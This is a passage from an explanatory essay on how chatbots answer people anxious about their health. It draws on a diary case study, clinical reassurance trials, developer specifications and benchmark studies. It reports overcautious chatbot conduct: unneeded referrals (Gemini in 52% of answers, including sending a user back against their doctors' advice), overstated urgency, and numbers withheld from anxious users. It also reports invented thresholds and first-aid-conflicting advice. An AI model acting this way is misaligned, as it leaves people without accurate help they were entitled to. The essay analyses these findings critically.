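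A later exchange shows how easily a chatbot can undo its own stopping point. In January 2026, Pan asked about his blood pressure after trying a new medication. ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring it if his readings stayed within certain ranges for the next 48 to 72 hours and he had no warning symptoms. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said yes and offered another set of criteria. Someone who favours one full answer would say the first reply was fine and the second should have referred him back to it.

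The diary also offers some evidence that explaining symptoms helps. Numb hands and feet had once made Pan fear a stroke. ChatGPT told him that rapid breathing lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the feeling came back, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. But in the same conversation, ChatGPT also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which conflicts with current first-aid guidance, and a good explanation can make people more willing to trust bad advice that comes with it.

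All of this comes from one man, a researcher who coded his own conversations. He had a psychiatrist, a counsellor and several monitoring devices. His attacks became less frequent over the three years, but he was also receiving medication and counselling, so the study can't show what ChatGPT contributed. Pan and colleagues present closure as a proposal that still needs testing.

### When the plan becomes something to check

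The most serious objection to this view is that a list of warning signs tells an anxious person what to look for. During another attack, Pan told ChatGPT that he had taken a sedative under his doctor's plan, and it listed the drug's serious reactions and their warning signs. His original fear had begun to ease, but now he worried that the medication might harm him and had new physical signs to check for.

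The answer about the headache has to include the list of warning signs, because the people who do have a tumour depend on it. But some signs lead to more checking than others. Nobody needs to check for a seizure or a hand that suddenly won't grip, but a worried person can cover one eye and test for a slight loss of vision at one side thirty times a night. The list for tonight should contain only changes that the person, or someone with them, would notice without trying.

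That choice risks missing subtle early signs of a tumour, particularly changes in thinking, so the plan has to rely on its time limit to catch them. If the person sees a GP after two weeks of headaches, the doctor can test vision and memory properly once, which spares the patient from testing them every evening. Pan similarly found that monitoring his own readings for one specific concern over a limited period made him worry less about each sensation, although a single bad report from his watch could still upset him.

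The time limit and any thresholds should come from a clinician. Pan and colleagues want monitoring instructions to follow the patient's existing care plan, "rather than thresholds invented by the chatbot". They also advise against routinely ending answers by asking for another symptom or reading. Before a flight in spring 2026, Pan asked ChatGPT whether to take extra medication, and each reply ended by asking him to classify his sensations. ChatGPT also gave its own opinion about the dose without reminding him to follow his doctor's instructions.

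It is also hard to decide what counts as a change, because anxious people can nearly always find something new to report, such as a twinge behind the other eye. The chatbot could check whether the new detail would have changed its first answer. A twinge wouldn't have, but weakness in one arm or a past cancer the person forgot to mention would. Pan's record includes a borderline case. He had learned to associate panic with a fast heart and *high* blood pressure, so a reading of about 90/40 with dizziness frightened him badly, and neither friends nor family could settle it. He called emergency services. If a chatbot had referred him to its earlier explanations of panic, those answers would have addressed a different problem.

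A full answer is also long, and terrified people may not be able to use it. During one attack, Pan could read an instruction to slow his breathing and type a reply, but he couldn't follow the instruction. The Dutch patients had a more ordinary version of this problem and wanted information one step at a time. So the AI may have to give the "one answer" in parts, with the verdict and the urgent signs first and the rest when the person is ready, but the content should stay the same.

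### What developers ask of their models

Several of the rules that chatbot companies publish for their models' behaviour bear on these steps. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for well-calibrated confidence and rules out even white lies, as well as technically true statements that create a false impression. These rules would forbid a flat "no" to someone who asks whether there is any chance at all of a tumour, and "I see no sign of one" from a chatbot that hasn't asked about any signs. Claude may still let compassion guide what it emphasises.

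The constitution tells Claude to consider people's long-term interests and not to encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it is of real value to them, not out of compulsion. That passage is about engagement in general, but it fits the person asking for the fifth time well. The constitution has no specific guidance on telling a frightened person about a tiny risk, or on repeated requests for reassurance. Where it discusses chances of one in a thousand and one in a million, it means the share of users who might misuse an answer to hurt others.

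The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). As a rule of thumb, its section on uncertainty recommends expressing it when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. For the flight, this means leaving out the remaining doubt, since the traveller can't act on it. For the headache, it means mentioning the doubt next to the signs that should make the person call for help.

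OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values on which the new edition rests. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. These definitions don't specify how to describe a chance of 1 in 1,000 or what to do when someone keeps asking. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, and a frightened person's fifth question seems to be one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious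 answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Mowshowitz quotes the passage most relevant to repeated questions, under which the model should consider both what users want now and how they might respond if they had time to think. The model may raise such considerations, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, a chatbot may tell someone that another answer probably won't help for long. It would have less justification for refusing to discuss the headache because it had privately concluded that the person was better off without an answer.

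The new edition also has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations, which a chatbot needs to recognise a question it answered last night. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the document describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect". The October 2025 edition also warns that ChatGPT may drop part of a very long conversation, keeping what is newest and most relevant, and that the user may not know which parts it can still see. After three hours of questions, the chatbot could therefore have lost its first answer. Saving that answer as a separate note would be a simple remedy.

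OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also presents tests for conversations with people in distress, and describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The tests cover emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Someone who asks about the same headache forty times may feel no attachment to the chatbot, so a model could do well on that test and still answer the question every time.

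One existing commitment limits what a chatbot may decline to answer. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition leaves the principles containing that promise unchanged. The warning signs for a headache are surely that kind of information. A chatbot that follows the Model Spec can decline to reassess the headache at half past one, but if the person asks which signs should make them call an ambulance, it has to list the signs again.

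## Does reassurance reduce worry, and for how long?

The four views differ on what happens in the hours and days after someone reads the answer. People who favour a plain verdict or one full answer expect most users to feel better and stay better. Therapists who decline to reassure expect users with health anxiety or OCD to lose that relief quickly and ask again.

Nearly all the evidence comes from medical clinics. The summary "reassurance doesn't work" could mean that normal test results don't calm patients, that a doctor's words don't, or that repeated reassurance makes patients more anxious. Each claim needs its own evidence. The largest body of randomised trials is about tests, which a chatbot can't carry out, so the results apply less directly to chatbots.

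### Normal test results

*Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) pooled 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to mean serious illness. In each trial, some patients had a diagnostic test and the others did not. The tests included endoscopy, heart tracings for chest pain and scans for back pain or headaches, according to MJA InSight+ (2013), a news site for Australian doctors.

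| Outcome | Trials | Tested compared with untested patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about illness | 3 | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| General anxiety | 2 | Standardised difference 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
| Symptoms that continued long-term | 10 | Odds ratio 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Later visits to a GP | 11, minus outliers | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.96 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among tested patients, and a standardised difference near 0 means the two groups were about equally anxious. Only the drop in visits is clearly distinguishable from no effect, and it appeared after Rolfe and Burton removed the trials whose results were furthest from the rest.

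"Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease" concludes that tests do little to reassure patients. That seems fair, but the result for worry comes from only three trials, and its confidence interval includes both a 45% cut in the odds of worry and a 39% rise. Eight of the review's 14 trials were about indigestion, and follow-up ranged from three weeks to 18 months.

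The trials measure how much a test adds to a consultation, so they also can't show that talking to patients is useless. The untested patients had seen a doctor too, and many of them presumably heard that a serious illness was unlikely.

*Are investigations anxiolytic or anxiogenic?* (Howard, Wessely and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial very close to the case of the person with a headache. The researchers offered a brain scan to about half of 150 patients at a London clinic who had headaches on most days. Three months later, those offered a scan were less worried that something serious was causing their headaches, but after a year the difference had gone. Among patients with high scores for anxiety or depression, those offered a scan had cost the health service £465 less by then, because they used less medical care. The researchers suspect that the saving came from fewer referrals by GPs,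 so the scan may have reassured the GPs too.

Petrie and Sherriff suggest in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* that the reassurance from a normal result wears off because patients may take the result to mean that "the doctor hasn't found what is wrong yet". The pain is still there, and nobody has explained it. *Opening Pandora's box* reports on 40 people who had an ultrasound scan of the heart, ten of them because of symptoms. All ten remained anxious about their hearts after a normal scan and a doctor's reassurance. Ten is a tiny sample, and the study had no comparison group.

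People without symptoms may find a normal result easier to accept. *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening* describes 560 women without symptoms who had a normal routine scan. Four months later, they were less distressed about ovarian cancer than they had been just before the scan. This study had no comparison group either, and distress measured minutes before a cancer scan is a poor guide to a person's usual level. Surprisingly, the women's estimates of their own risk did not change, even though their distress fell.

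### Explanations

To find out whether an explanation reassures patients, researchers have to give everyone the same test and vary what they tell them. Petrie, Müller and colleagues did this in *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance* (2007), with 92 patients in Auckland who had chest pain and were about to have an exercise test of the heart. One group received the clinic's standard sheet, which covered what to wear and what would happen. Another also read a pamphlet explaining what a normal result would mean and what else could cause the pain. A third group read the pamphlet and then discussed it briefly with a psychologist.

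The psychologist told them that many people with chest pain worry about their hearts, and that a normal result would mean their risk of coronary disease was as low as anyone's. The psychologist also said that the pain was real even if the heart wasn't causing it, and that many of the other causes were less serious. After the test, a doctor told every patient with a normal result that it showed no heart disease.

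Fifteen patients had abnormal results and left the study. The rest answered five questions, which gave a reassurance score from 0 to 50. A month later, the patients who had talked to the psychologist scored highest, and 17% of them still reported chest pain, compared with 28% of those who had only read the pamphlet and 36% of those with the standard sheet.

*An intervention to reassure patients about test results* (Hicks, Cocks and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 120 patients at a chest-pain clinic in Manchester. All of them read a pamphlet, and half also talked to a nurse for 5 to 15 minutes, but adding the talk made no difference.

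| Group | Average score at one month | Average score at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland, standard sheet | 34.4 | Not measured |
| Auckland, pamphlet | 38.4 | Not measured |
| Auckland, pamphlet and talk | 43.4 | Not measured |
| Manchester, pamphlet | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| Manchester, pamphlet and talk | 34.2 | 35.3 |

Several differences between the trials could explain the conflict. The Manchester nurse had no psychological training. Patients there often had more than one test, and the staff may have explained the results so well that the talk had little to add. The Auckland patients had waited about seven or eight weeks for their test, which gave them longer to convince themselves that something was wrong. The Manchester scores also include the 14% of patients who turned out to have heart disease and the 10% whose results were inconclusive. Among patients whose pain did not come from the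 heart, the talk may have helped slightly at one month, but not at six.

The Auckland result may also have been due to chance. Petrie and colleagues analysed only 77 patients, and they call the trial a proof of principle that needs repeating. Their most striking figure is that 69% of patients were still "reassured" a month after the talk, compared with 35% of those given the standard sheet. But they counted patients as reassured only if they scored above the median for the whole sample, so about half had to count as not reassured, however calm they felt. Hicks and colleagues used the same definition, and 34 of the patients they classed as "not reassured" had rated their reassurance by the test at 8 or more out of 10.

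Neither trial shows whether the pamphlet alone helps. The Auckland trial was too small to detect a difference in average scores between the pamphlet and the standard sheet, and everyone in the Manchester trial received a pamphlet. This matters for chatbots because a written explanation is the part of the treatment most like what they produce.

Research on back pain gives better evidence because the samples are larger. In *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance* (2015), Adrian Traeger and colleagues pooled 14 controlled trials with 4,872 patients who had recent low back pain. Doctors, nurses or physiotherapists taught some patients about their condition, while the others had usual care or a control version of the teaching. Those who were taught were less fearful and worried than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations in the short term and 0.15 in the long term.

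Those effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient who had the teaching would be less worried than a randomly chosen patient who hadn't about 56% of the time at first and 54% later, compared with 50% if the teaching had no effect. But the benefit lasted, whereas the trials of tests did not show a lasting reduction in worry. Teaching by doctors reassured patients significantly more than teaching by other staff, and it is unclear where a chatbot would rank.

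Traeger and colleagues calculate that clinicians have to teach 17 patients to prevent one later visit for back pain. The equivalent figure for tests is 20. In *Reassurance*, the blogger @afrakt quotes their estimate that preventing one $100 visit costs about $1,700 in teaching or $4,000 to $16,000 in tests. Both are poor value in a clinic, but a chatbot can give the same explanation for almost nothing, so even a small benefit might be worth having.

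In a later trial, *Effect of Intensive Patient Education vs Placebo Patient Education on Outcomes*, Traeger, Lee and colleagues gave some patients with new back pain two one-hour sessions of teaching. The others spent the same time with a clinician who listened sympathetically but offered no information or advice. The teaching did not reduce pain more than the listening did. But after a week, the taught patients felt more reassured that nothing serious was causing their pain, as the medical writer Lara Pullen reports, and their attitudes to pain were still better after a year. This supports the idea that explanations reassure people in a way sympathy alone does not, although two hours of teaching is far more than a chatbot's reply.

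### The most anxious patients

Reassurance can work on average and still fail for some people, and those who ask chatbots about the same headache every night may be among them. The study that shows this best, *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997), followed 50 patients in an English hospital after a doctor had examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing was seriously wrong. The researchers divided the patients into three groups of about equal size, using a health anxiety questionnaire the patients had already filled in.

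Patients' worry and their belief that something was seriously wrong fell in all three groups immediately after the doctor spoke to them. Among patients with low or medium health anxiety, both ratings stayed down. In the most anxious third, they returned to near their earlier level within 24 hours and stayed there for a year. The doctor would not have known, because 49 of the 50 patients said straight afterwards that they felt reassured, and the other had not filled in the form.

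The questionnaire predicted who would still be worried a week and a month later, even after the researchers adjusted for general anxiety. By the end of the year, that link had weakened, and most of the improvements in the calmer groups were no longer statistically significant, although those groups' average ratings had hardly changed.

Lucock and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that they chose some of the analyses after seeing the results. They also took the "before" ratings half an hour before an unpleasant procedure, so part of the fall in worry may have been relief that it was over. This makes the return of worry in the most anxious patients more striking. A day after the procedure, they were at home with a normal result but about as worried as they had been in the waiting room.

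These patients were the most anxious third at an ordinary clinic, and the researchers did not choose them for having a disorder. If chatbot users are similar, reassurance may wear off within a day for many more people than the few percent who have health anxiety or OCD. But gastroscopy patients have usually had symptoms for some time, so this is probably less common among people asking about a new headache.

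### What people remember hearing

Worry might return because patients remember the reassurance as weaker than it was. The same team tested this in *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* (Lucock, White and colleagues, 1998). Straight after the consultation, the doctor and each of 50 gastroscopy patients separately rated how certain the doctor had been, on a five-point scale from "definitely nothing wrong" to "definitely something wrong". Patients with high health anxiety tended to rate the doctor as less certain than the other patients did. They still did after a month, but not after a year, when their worry had been back for a long time. Faulty memory is therefore unlikely to fully explain why worry returns.

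Rief, Heitmüller and colleagues (2006), in *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms*, controlled what people heard by playing them a recording of a doctor giving test results to someone with abdominal pain. The listeners were 33 patients with physical symptoms that doctors couldn't explain, 22 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people. In the recording, which lasted a little over two minutes, the doctor ruled out two causes, in phrases such as "definitely not a stomach flu", and called two others, including bowel cancer, very unlikely.

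The participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely *the doctor* thought each cause was. Because the question was about what he had said, their own opinion of the symptoms should not have affected their answers. The healthy and the depressed participants gave low ratings, but the patients with unexplained symptoms remembered the doctor giving these causes a chance of about 15% on average.

The patients with unexplained symptoms distorted only the medical message, so a generally poor memory doesn't explain the difference. The three groups did equally well at repeating strings of digits. They also listened to two other recordings by the same speaker, one about a neighbour who hadn't received an invitation to a barbecue and one about a car with engine trouble, and did not differ significantly in the likelihoods they remembered from those.

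The patients with unexplained symptoms also gave higher ratings to the causes the doctor had ruled out than to the ones he had called very unlikely. Healthy people did the opposite, as one would expect. The experiment can't show whether a flat "no" makes anxious people suspicious, because the doctor used the two wordings for different illnesses. Stomach flu is common and bowel cancer is rare, so a patient might find it harder to believe that a doctor had really excluded the flu. To test the wording, the researchers would have had to describe the same illness both ways.

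The study has other considerable limits. Participants heard only one medical recording, and it concerned an imaginary patient rather than their own health. The patients came from a psychosomatic hospital, where people usually arrive after years of other treatment, and only four of the 33 had hypochondriasis. Across all participants, those with more health anxiety did remember higher likelihoods, but the correlation was just 0.26, so health anxiety accounted for about 7% of the variation.

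Rief and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients to summarise what they have heard. That supports the teach-back question at the end of a full answer, though a chatbot would have to ask about the likelihood as well as the warning signs, for example "How likely did I say a tumour was?" A chatbot's reply also stays on the screen, so a user who remembers "15%" can scroll up and find "almost certainly not", which a patient who has left the clinic can't do. Written answers may not prevent the distortion, though, since people can misread a sentence as well as misremember it.

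There is some evidence that the drawback of the "1 in X" format extends to people who worry about illness. In a later experiment on people with somatoform disorders, a diagnosis that covers many such patients, likelihoods written as "1:100" caused more concern than the same likelihoods written as "1%", and positive framing reduced concern.

The studies of gastroscopy patients and of the recorded doctor are small and old, but *Art and Science of Providing Reassurance*, a May 2026 article for American family doctors, still cites both.

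### Does repeated reassurance do harm?

Therapists who decline to reassure also think that each answer strengthens the urge to ask again. Lucock and colleagues read their gastroscopy results as support for this, because the theory predicts that worry will drop sharply and then return. But the worry returned to about its starting level, not above it, which could also happen if reassurance wore off without making worry any worse. The study had no group that went without reassurance, so it can't show how these patients' worry would have changed without it.

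*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* comes closer to showing harm. The researchers recorded appointments with 95 people whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission, and measured their anxiety before the first appointment, right after it, a week later and before the next one. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the appointments. Anxiety fell after the first appointment but had returned by the second. The size of the immediate fall was unrelated to the amount or kind of reassurance, so patients may just have been glad that the appointment was over.

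According to the paper's abstract, certain forms of reassurance predicted rising anxiety, particularly in the most anxious patients. One was spontaneous reassurance, such as "you look well", which the doctor offered before the patient had raised any concern. Patients who heard more of it were more anxious by the next appointment, but the link was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors (P = 0.12). They also found that the rise was concentrated among patients who had been very anxious to begin with, a pattern that deserves a proper test but comes from one of many analyses of a small sample.

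A different link remained after the adjustment. When doctors responded to a symptom by offering a plan, patients were more anxious a week later (P = 0.01). "Plan" here meant statements such as "we will do some tests", and patients waiting for tests have good reason to be anxious. Doctors also order tests for the symptoms that worry them most. The researchers deliberately left out remarks like "if you have problems call us", which are much closer to what a chatbot would say about warning signs. The finding is therefore an argument against sending frightened people for tests they don't need, but it has little bearing on whether an answer should include safety-netting.

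There is some evidence on the other side. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a study of 110 people with irritable bowel syndrome who saw a hospital doctor several times. Their anxiety and fear of cancer fell between the first and last visits. They improved more when the doctor had correctly understood what they thought was causing their symptoms, and when they saw the same doctor throughout. The study had no comparison group, so the patients might have improved anyway, but it does show that fear does not always rise when patients repeatedly see a reassuring doctor. However, the doctors probably didn't just repeat one answer at each visit. A good doctor would have used the visits to learn more about the patient, which is different from telling someone for the fifth time in a night that their headache is harmless.

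None of these studies found that one honest answer did harm. In the trials that varied what clinicians told people, those who heard a fuller explanation ended up slightly less worried or no different. Even the most anxious gastroscopy patients felt better for a day or part of one before returning to where they had been. Any argument against answering a user's first question therefore has to rest on theory. There is more evidence against answering a fifth request for the same reassurance, since patients themselves describe the cycle of seeking it and relief in the most anxious is demonstrably short, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to receive the same reassurance once or many times.

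A chatbot company could run that experiment more easily than a hospital could. It would recruit people who often ask about the same fear and give them all a full first answer. When they asked again with nothing new to report, the chatbot would give half of them a fresh answer each time and refer the other half to the first answer. The researchers would then count how often each group asked over the following weeks, and measure how worried people were five minutes after the reply and again the next morning. They would also have to check whether the people referred to the first answer had stopped worrying or had just taken the question to a different chatbot.

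## How chatbots answer when the user sounds anxious

Before chatbots, people who worried about a symptom usually typed it into a search engine, and the results often mentioned a more serious illness. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz counted how often the top ten results for "headache" on Microsoft's search engine of the time mentioned three possible causes. Tension made up 48% of the mentions, caffeine withdrawal 26% and brain tumours 26%. Anyone who mistook those shares for probabilities would have put the risk of a tumour about 260 times too high. For "muscle twitches", half of the mentions were of ALS, a fatal nerve disease that about 1 in 55,000 Americans develops each year. Results from Microsoft's specialised health site mentioned neither brain tumours nor ALS.

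White and Horvitz also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, and about one in five said that looking up ordinary symptoms always or often led them to read about serious illnesses. The survey and the search logs can't show how often this reading made people more anxious, since some may just have been curious.

A chatbot could do better than a search engine, because it writes one answer instead of listing ten pages and can say how common each cause is. AI search tools haven't always done so. *Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how Google's AI Overview and Perplexity answered people worried about complications of medical procedures. At most 5% of the time, the answers mentioned that a complication was rare.

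### Fewer numbers for worried people

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested whether a chatbot is less likely to give a number to someone who sounds frightened. In March 2025, the researchers asked each of four models 800 questions, worded as a patient might word them, about what terms such as "rare" and "common" mean. They used ten terms, varied how serious the condition was, and made some of the questions sound anxious.

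The table shows how often the models gave no number. Jackson and colleagues report the rates for anxious questions and for all questions. The rates for calm questions are calculated from those two, assuming half the questions were anxious, an assumption that fits the reported margins of error.

| Model | No number, calm wording (calculated) | No number, anxious wording | No number, severe condition |
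|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | about 89% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | about 92% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | about 61% | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 42.8% | 38.5% |

Across the four models, anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean the models left out numbers 4.63 times as often. Claude left them out roughly twice as often when the wording was anxious, while ChatGPT and Gemini hardly ever gave a number, whatever the wording.

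Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this could be a useful adjustment to a worried reader. But the extra words could also be a long list of causes and referrals that leaves the person no better informed, and a word count doesn't show which it is.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to give a single number every time.

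| Word | Official European meaning | Average lay estimate | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | Grok 1.6%, Gemini 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 11.8% | Grok 9.5%, Claude 15.0% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30.0% | Grok 13.8%, Gemini 55.5% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36.2% | Claude 16.5%, Gemini 65.5% |

The models' average for "rare" is about 1 in 24, or 42 times the top of the official range. It's even further from the American definition of a rare disease, which Vanderbilt Health calculates as fewer than 1 in 1,650 people. The models' number is still closer than a typical reader's own guess of 10%. But someone whose doctor had called a side effect rare could come away worrying about a precise figure that is dozens of times too high.

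These averages come from calm questions about mild conditions. Anxious wording or a severe condition significantly changed the number in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, so a frightened person and a calm one could get different numbers for the same word.

All of these questions were about vocabulary, so a model that won't give a number for "rare" might still tell someone that about 1 in 1,000 people with their kind of headache has a tumour. Developers have also replaced all four models since March 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

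### Caution by default

Some of the caution chatbots show anxious users has nothing to do with how those users sound. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, researchers gave models descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each needed care. In 88% of their mistakes, the models overstated the urgency. With an ordinary prompt, they recognised only 13.4% of the cases in which patients could safely look after themselves.

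Guo and colleagues studied how this caution affects chatbots' answers to questions typical of OCD. Two members of the team who have or have had OCD wrote 21 questions based on worries they had had or could imagine. In August 2025 the team typed them into the public web versions of three chatbots, without mentioning any diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19% and the Chinese model Qwen in none. Gemini acknowledged that the risk was low in 62% of its answers, GPT-5 in 95% and Qwen in all of them.

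One person had passed a dog in the street, wasn't sure whether it had touched them, and asked whether they should worry about rabies. Gemini told them to treat any skin the dog's saliva might have reached and to contact medical authorities straight away. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low and explained why, but neither mentioned that the doubt about being touched might itself be a sign of OCD.

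Another user had chest pain that doctors had found harmless more than 20 times, and the doctors had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it was not a medical professional and that the user should see one if worried. This is the worst advice of the set because it sends the user back for another check against their doctors' advice. GPT-5 said that the user didn't need to go to the emergency room, suggested ways to manage the anxiety, and said what kind of change would need attention.

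Responses to a trick question suggest that alarming words alone can trigger caution. The user in the question had a small, deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini and Qwen usually urged immediate medical attention, while GPT-5 correctly interpreted the bat as sports equipment.

Gemini's 52% is only 11 of 21 answers. One of the question writers also judged the answers, and a second person who checked ten of them agreed only moderately with the first. The chatbots probably do differ on unnecessary visits and on acknowledging low risk, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

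The three chatbots raised the possibility of anxiety in only 33% to 43% of their answers. *BayesBench* (2026) simulated patients who described the same symptoms in different styles, including an anxious patient who exaggerated them, and found that models could infer the style from the messages. A model can apparently detect anxiety without mentioning it, so the three chatbots might have been able to raise it more often, although simulated patients may be easier to read than real ones.

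### When a patient fears the operation

The tests described so far used models that are now fairly old. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also kept the medical facts identical while changing the emotion, which makes the emotion's effect easier to see.

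Their 67 real cases were patients with a bulge in a brain artery, called an aneurysm, that had not burst. Doctors have to weigh the danger that an aneurysm will burst against the danger of operating. A team of specialists had recommended watching 49 of the patients and treating 18. Each model received every case in four versions: a doctor's description, the same facts told calmly by the patient, the patient's account with a stated fear about the treatment, and the patient's account with a stated fear about leaving the aneurysm alone. The researchers ran each version five times and took the majority answer. The table adds up the three models' answers.

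| Version | Don't treat | Treat | No clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's description | 117 | 84 | 0 |
| Calm patient | 119 | 74 | 8 |
| Patient afraid of treatment | 118 | 68 | 15 |
| Patient afraid of no treatment | 117 | 71 | 13 |

Excluding cases where a model made no definite recommendation, between 78% and 97% of recommendations stayed the same, depending on the model and the comparison. When a recommendation changed after the patient expressed fear, it moved away from the specialists' choice 18 times and towards it 10 times. Narayan and colleagues take this as a warning, but the numbers are small. If fear were equally likely to move a recommendation in either direction, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

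Speaking as a patient seems to matter more than sounding afraid. Replacing the doctor's description with the calm patient's account changed 38 recommendations, compared with 28 for the two kinds of fear together. Those 38 changes were split almost evenly between better and worse recommendations. Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases, and both Gemini and ChatGPT moved from open surgery towards a less invasive procedure.

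When patients said they were afraid of treatment, Claude gave no clear recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases (19.4%), up from four when they were calm. In ten cases it switched from recommending treatment to giving no clear recommendation. ChatGPT made that switch at most once in any version.

Narayan and colleagues call Claude's behaviour "clinically sterile" and say that it fails patients when they most need guidance. That seems a little harsh, because when the medical case is finely balanced, a patient's dread of surgery is a legitimate reason to hesitate, and a good surgeon would want to discuss it before recommending anything. The criticism would be much stronger for a headache with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a tumour, where the medical case isn't finely balanced, but nobody in this study asked about a danger that small.

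The chatbots' wording changed more than their advice did. When patients feared that an untreated aneurysm would burst, 85% of Gemini's answers opened with sympathy and only 4.5% gave the recommendation within the first 50 characters. When patients feared treatment, the figures were 40% and 30%. Gemini also used more confident language with patients who feared a burst than any other model used with either group. ChatGPT gave the recommendation within the first 50 characters about half the time and showed almost no sympathy. Claude's answers were more than twice as long as ChatGPT's, and over 90% contained a medical disclaimer.

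### Replies to people who want reassurance

In a bachelor's thesis finished at Leiden University in July 2026, Wang built a test of how models treat people who mainly want to hear that they are safe. GPT-5.4 sorted through about 1,900 Reddit posts and picked out 959 that sought reassurance. Wang turned 360 of them into prompts, a third about health or safety, a third about decisions, and a third about relationships or self-worth.

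Four models answered each prompt once, and GPT-5.4 checked every reply for eight behaviours. Wang expects the first four behaviours in the table to keep the cycle of reassurance going and the other four to interrupt it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds more certain than the evidence allows | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
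| Invites more analysis or discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Endorses the user's fear or self-blame | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| Admits what it can't know | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Helps the user reason it out | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Suggests ways to cope with the anxiety | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download and run, nearly always gave a definite answer and then stopped. GPT-5.4 and Claude were less definite and usually invited the user to continue the conversation. Claude was the most likely to tell users that they were seeking reassurance, though it did so in fewer than four in ten replies.

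Three people labelled 100 of the posts as seeking reassurance or not, and their labels agreed well with GPT-5.4's. Agreement ranged from 0.775 to 0.896 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about as high as the three people's agreement with each other. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's scoring of the replies in this way, and GPT-5.4 had written a quarter of them.

The scoring also has a more basic problem, which one of Wang's examples shows. A 21-year-old with an intense fear of ALS asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 replied that it couldn't, and the judge marked this as excessive certainty. But the statement is true, and a less certain one would have been misleading. The 82% in the table therefore probably includes some correct replies, so it can't be read as the share of GPT-5.4's replies that overstated the facts.

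The rest of the ALS reply was close to a good full answer. It recommended one ordinary doctor's appointment, explained that reassurance helps only for a moment, and suggested slow breathing or a walk. Then it offered to check whether the frightening symptoms fitted anxiety better than ALS. That offer restarts the checking that the reply had just advised against. Pan noticed the same habit in his own conversations, and it's the easiest problem in the table for a developer to fix.

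### A milder result for OCD

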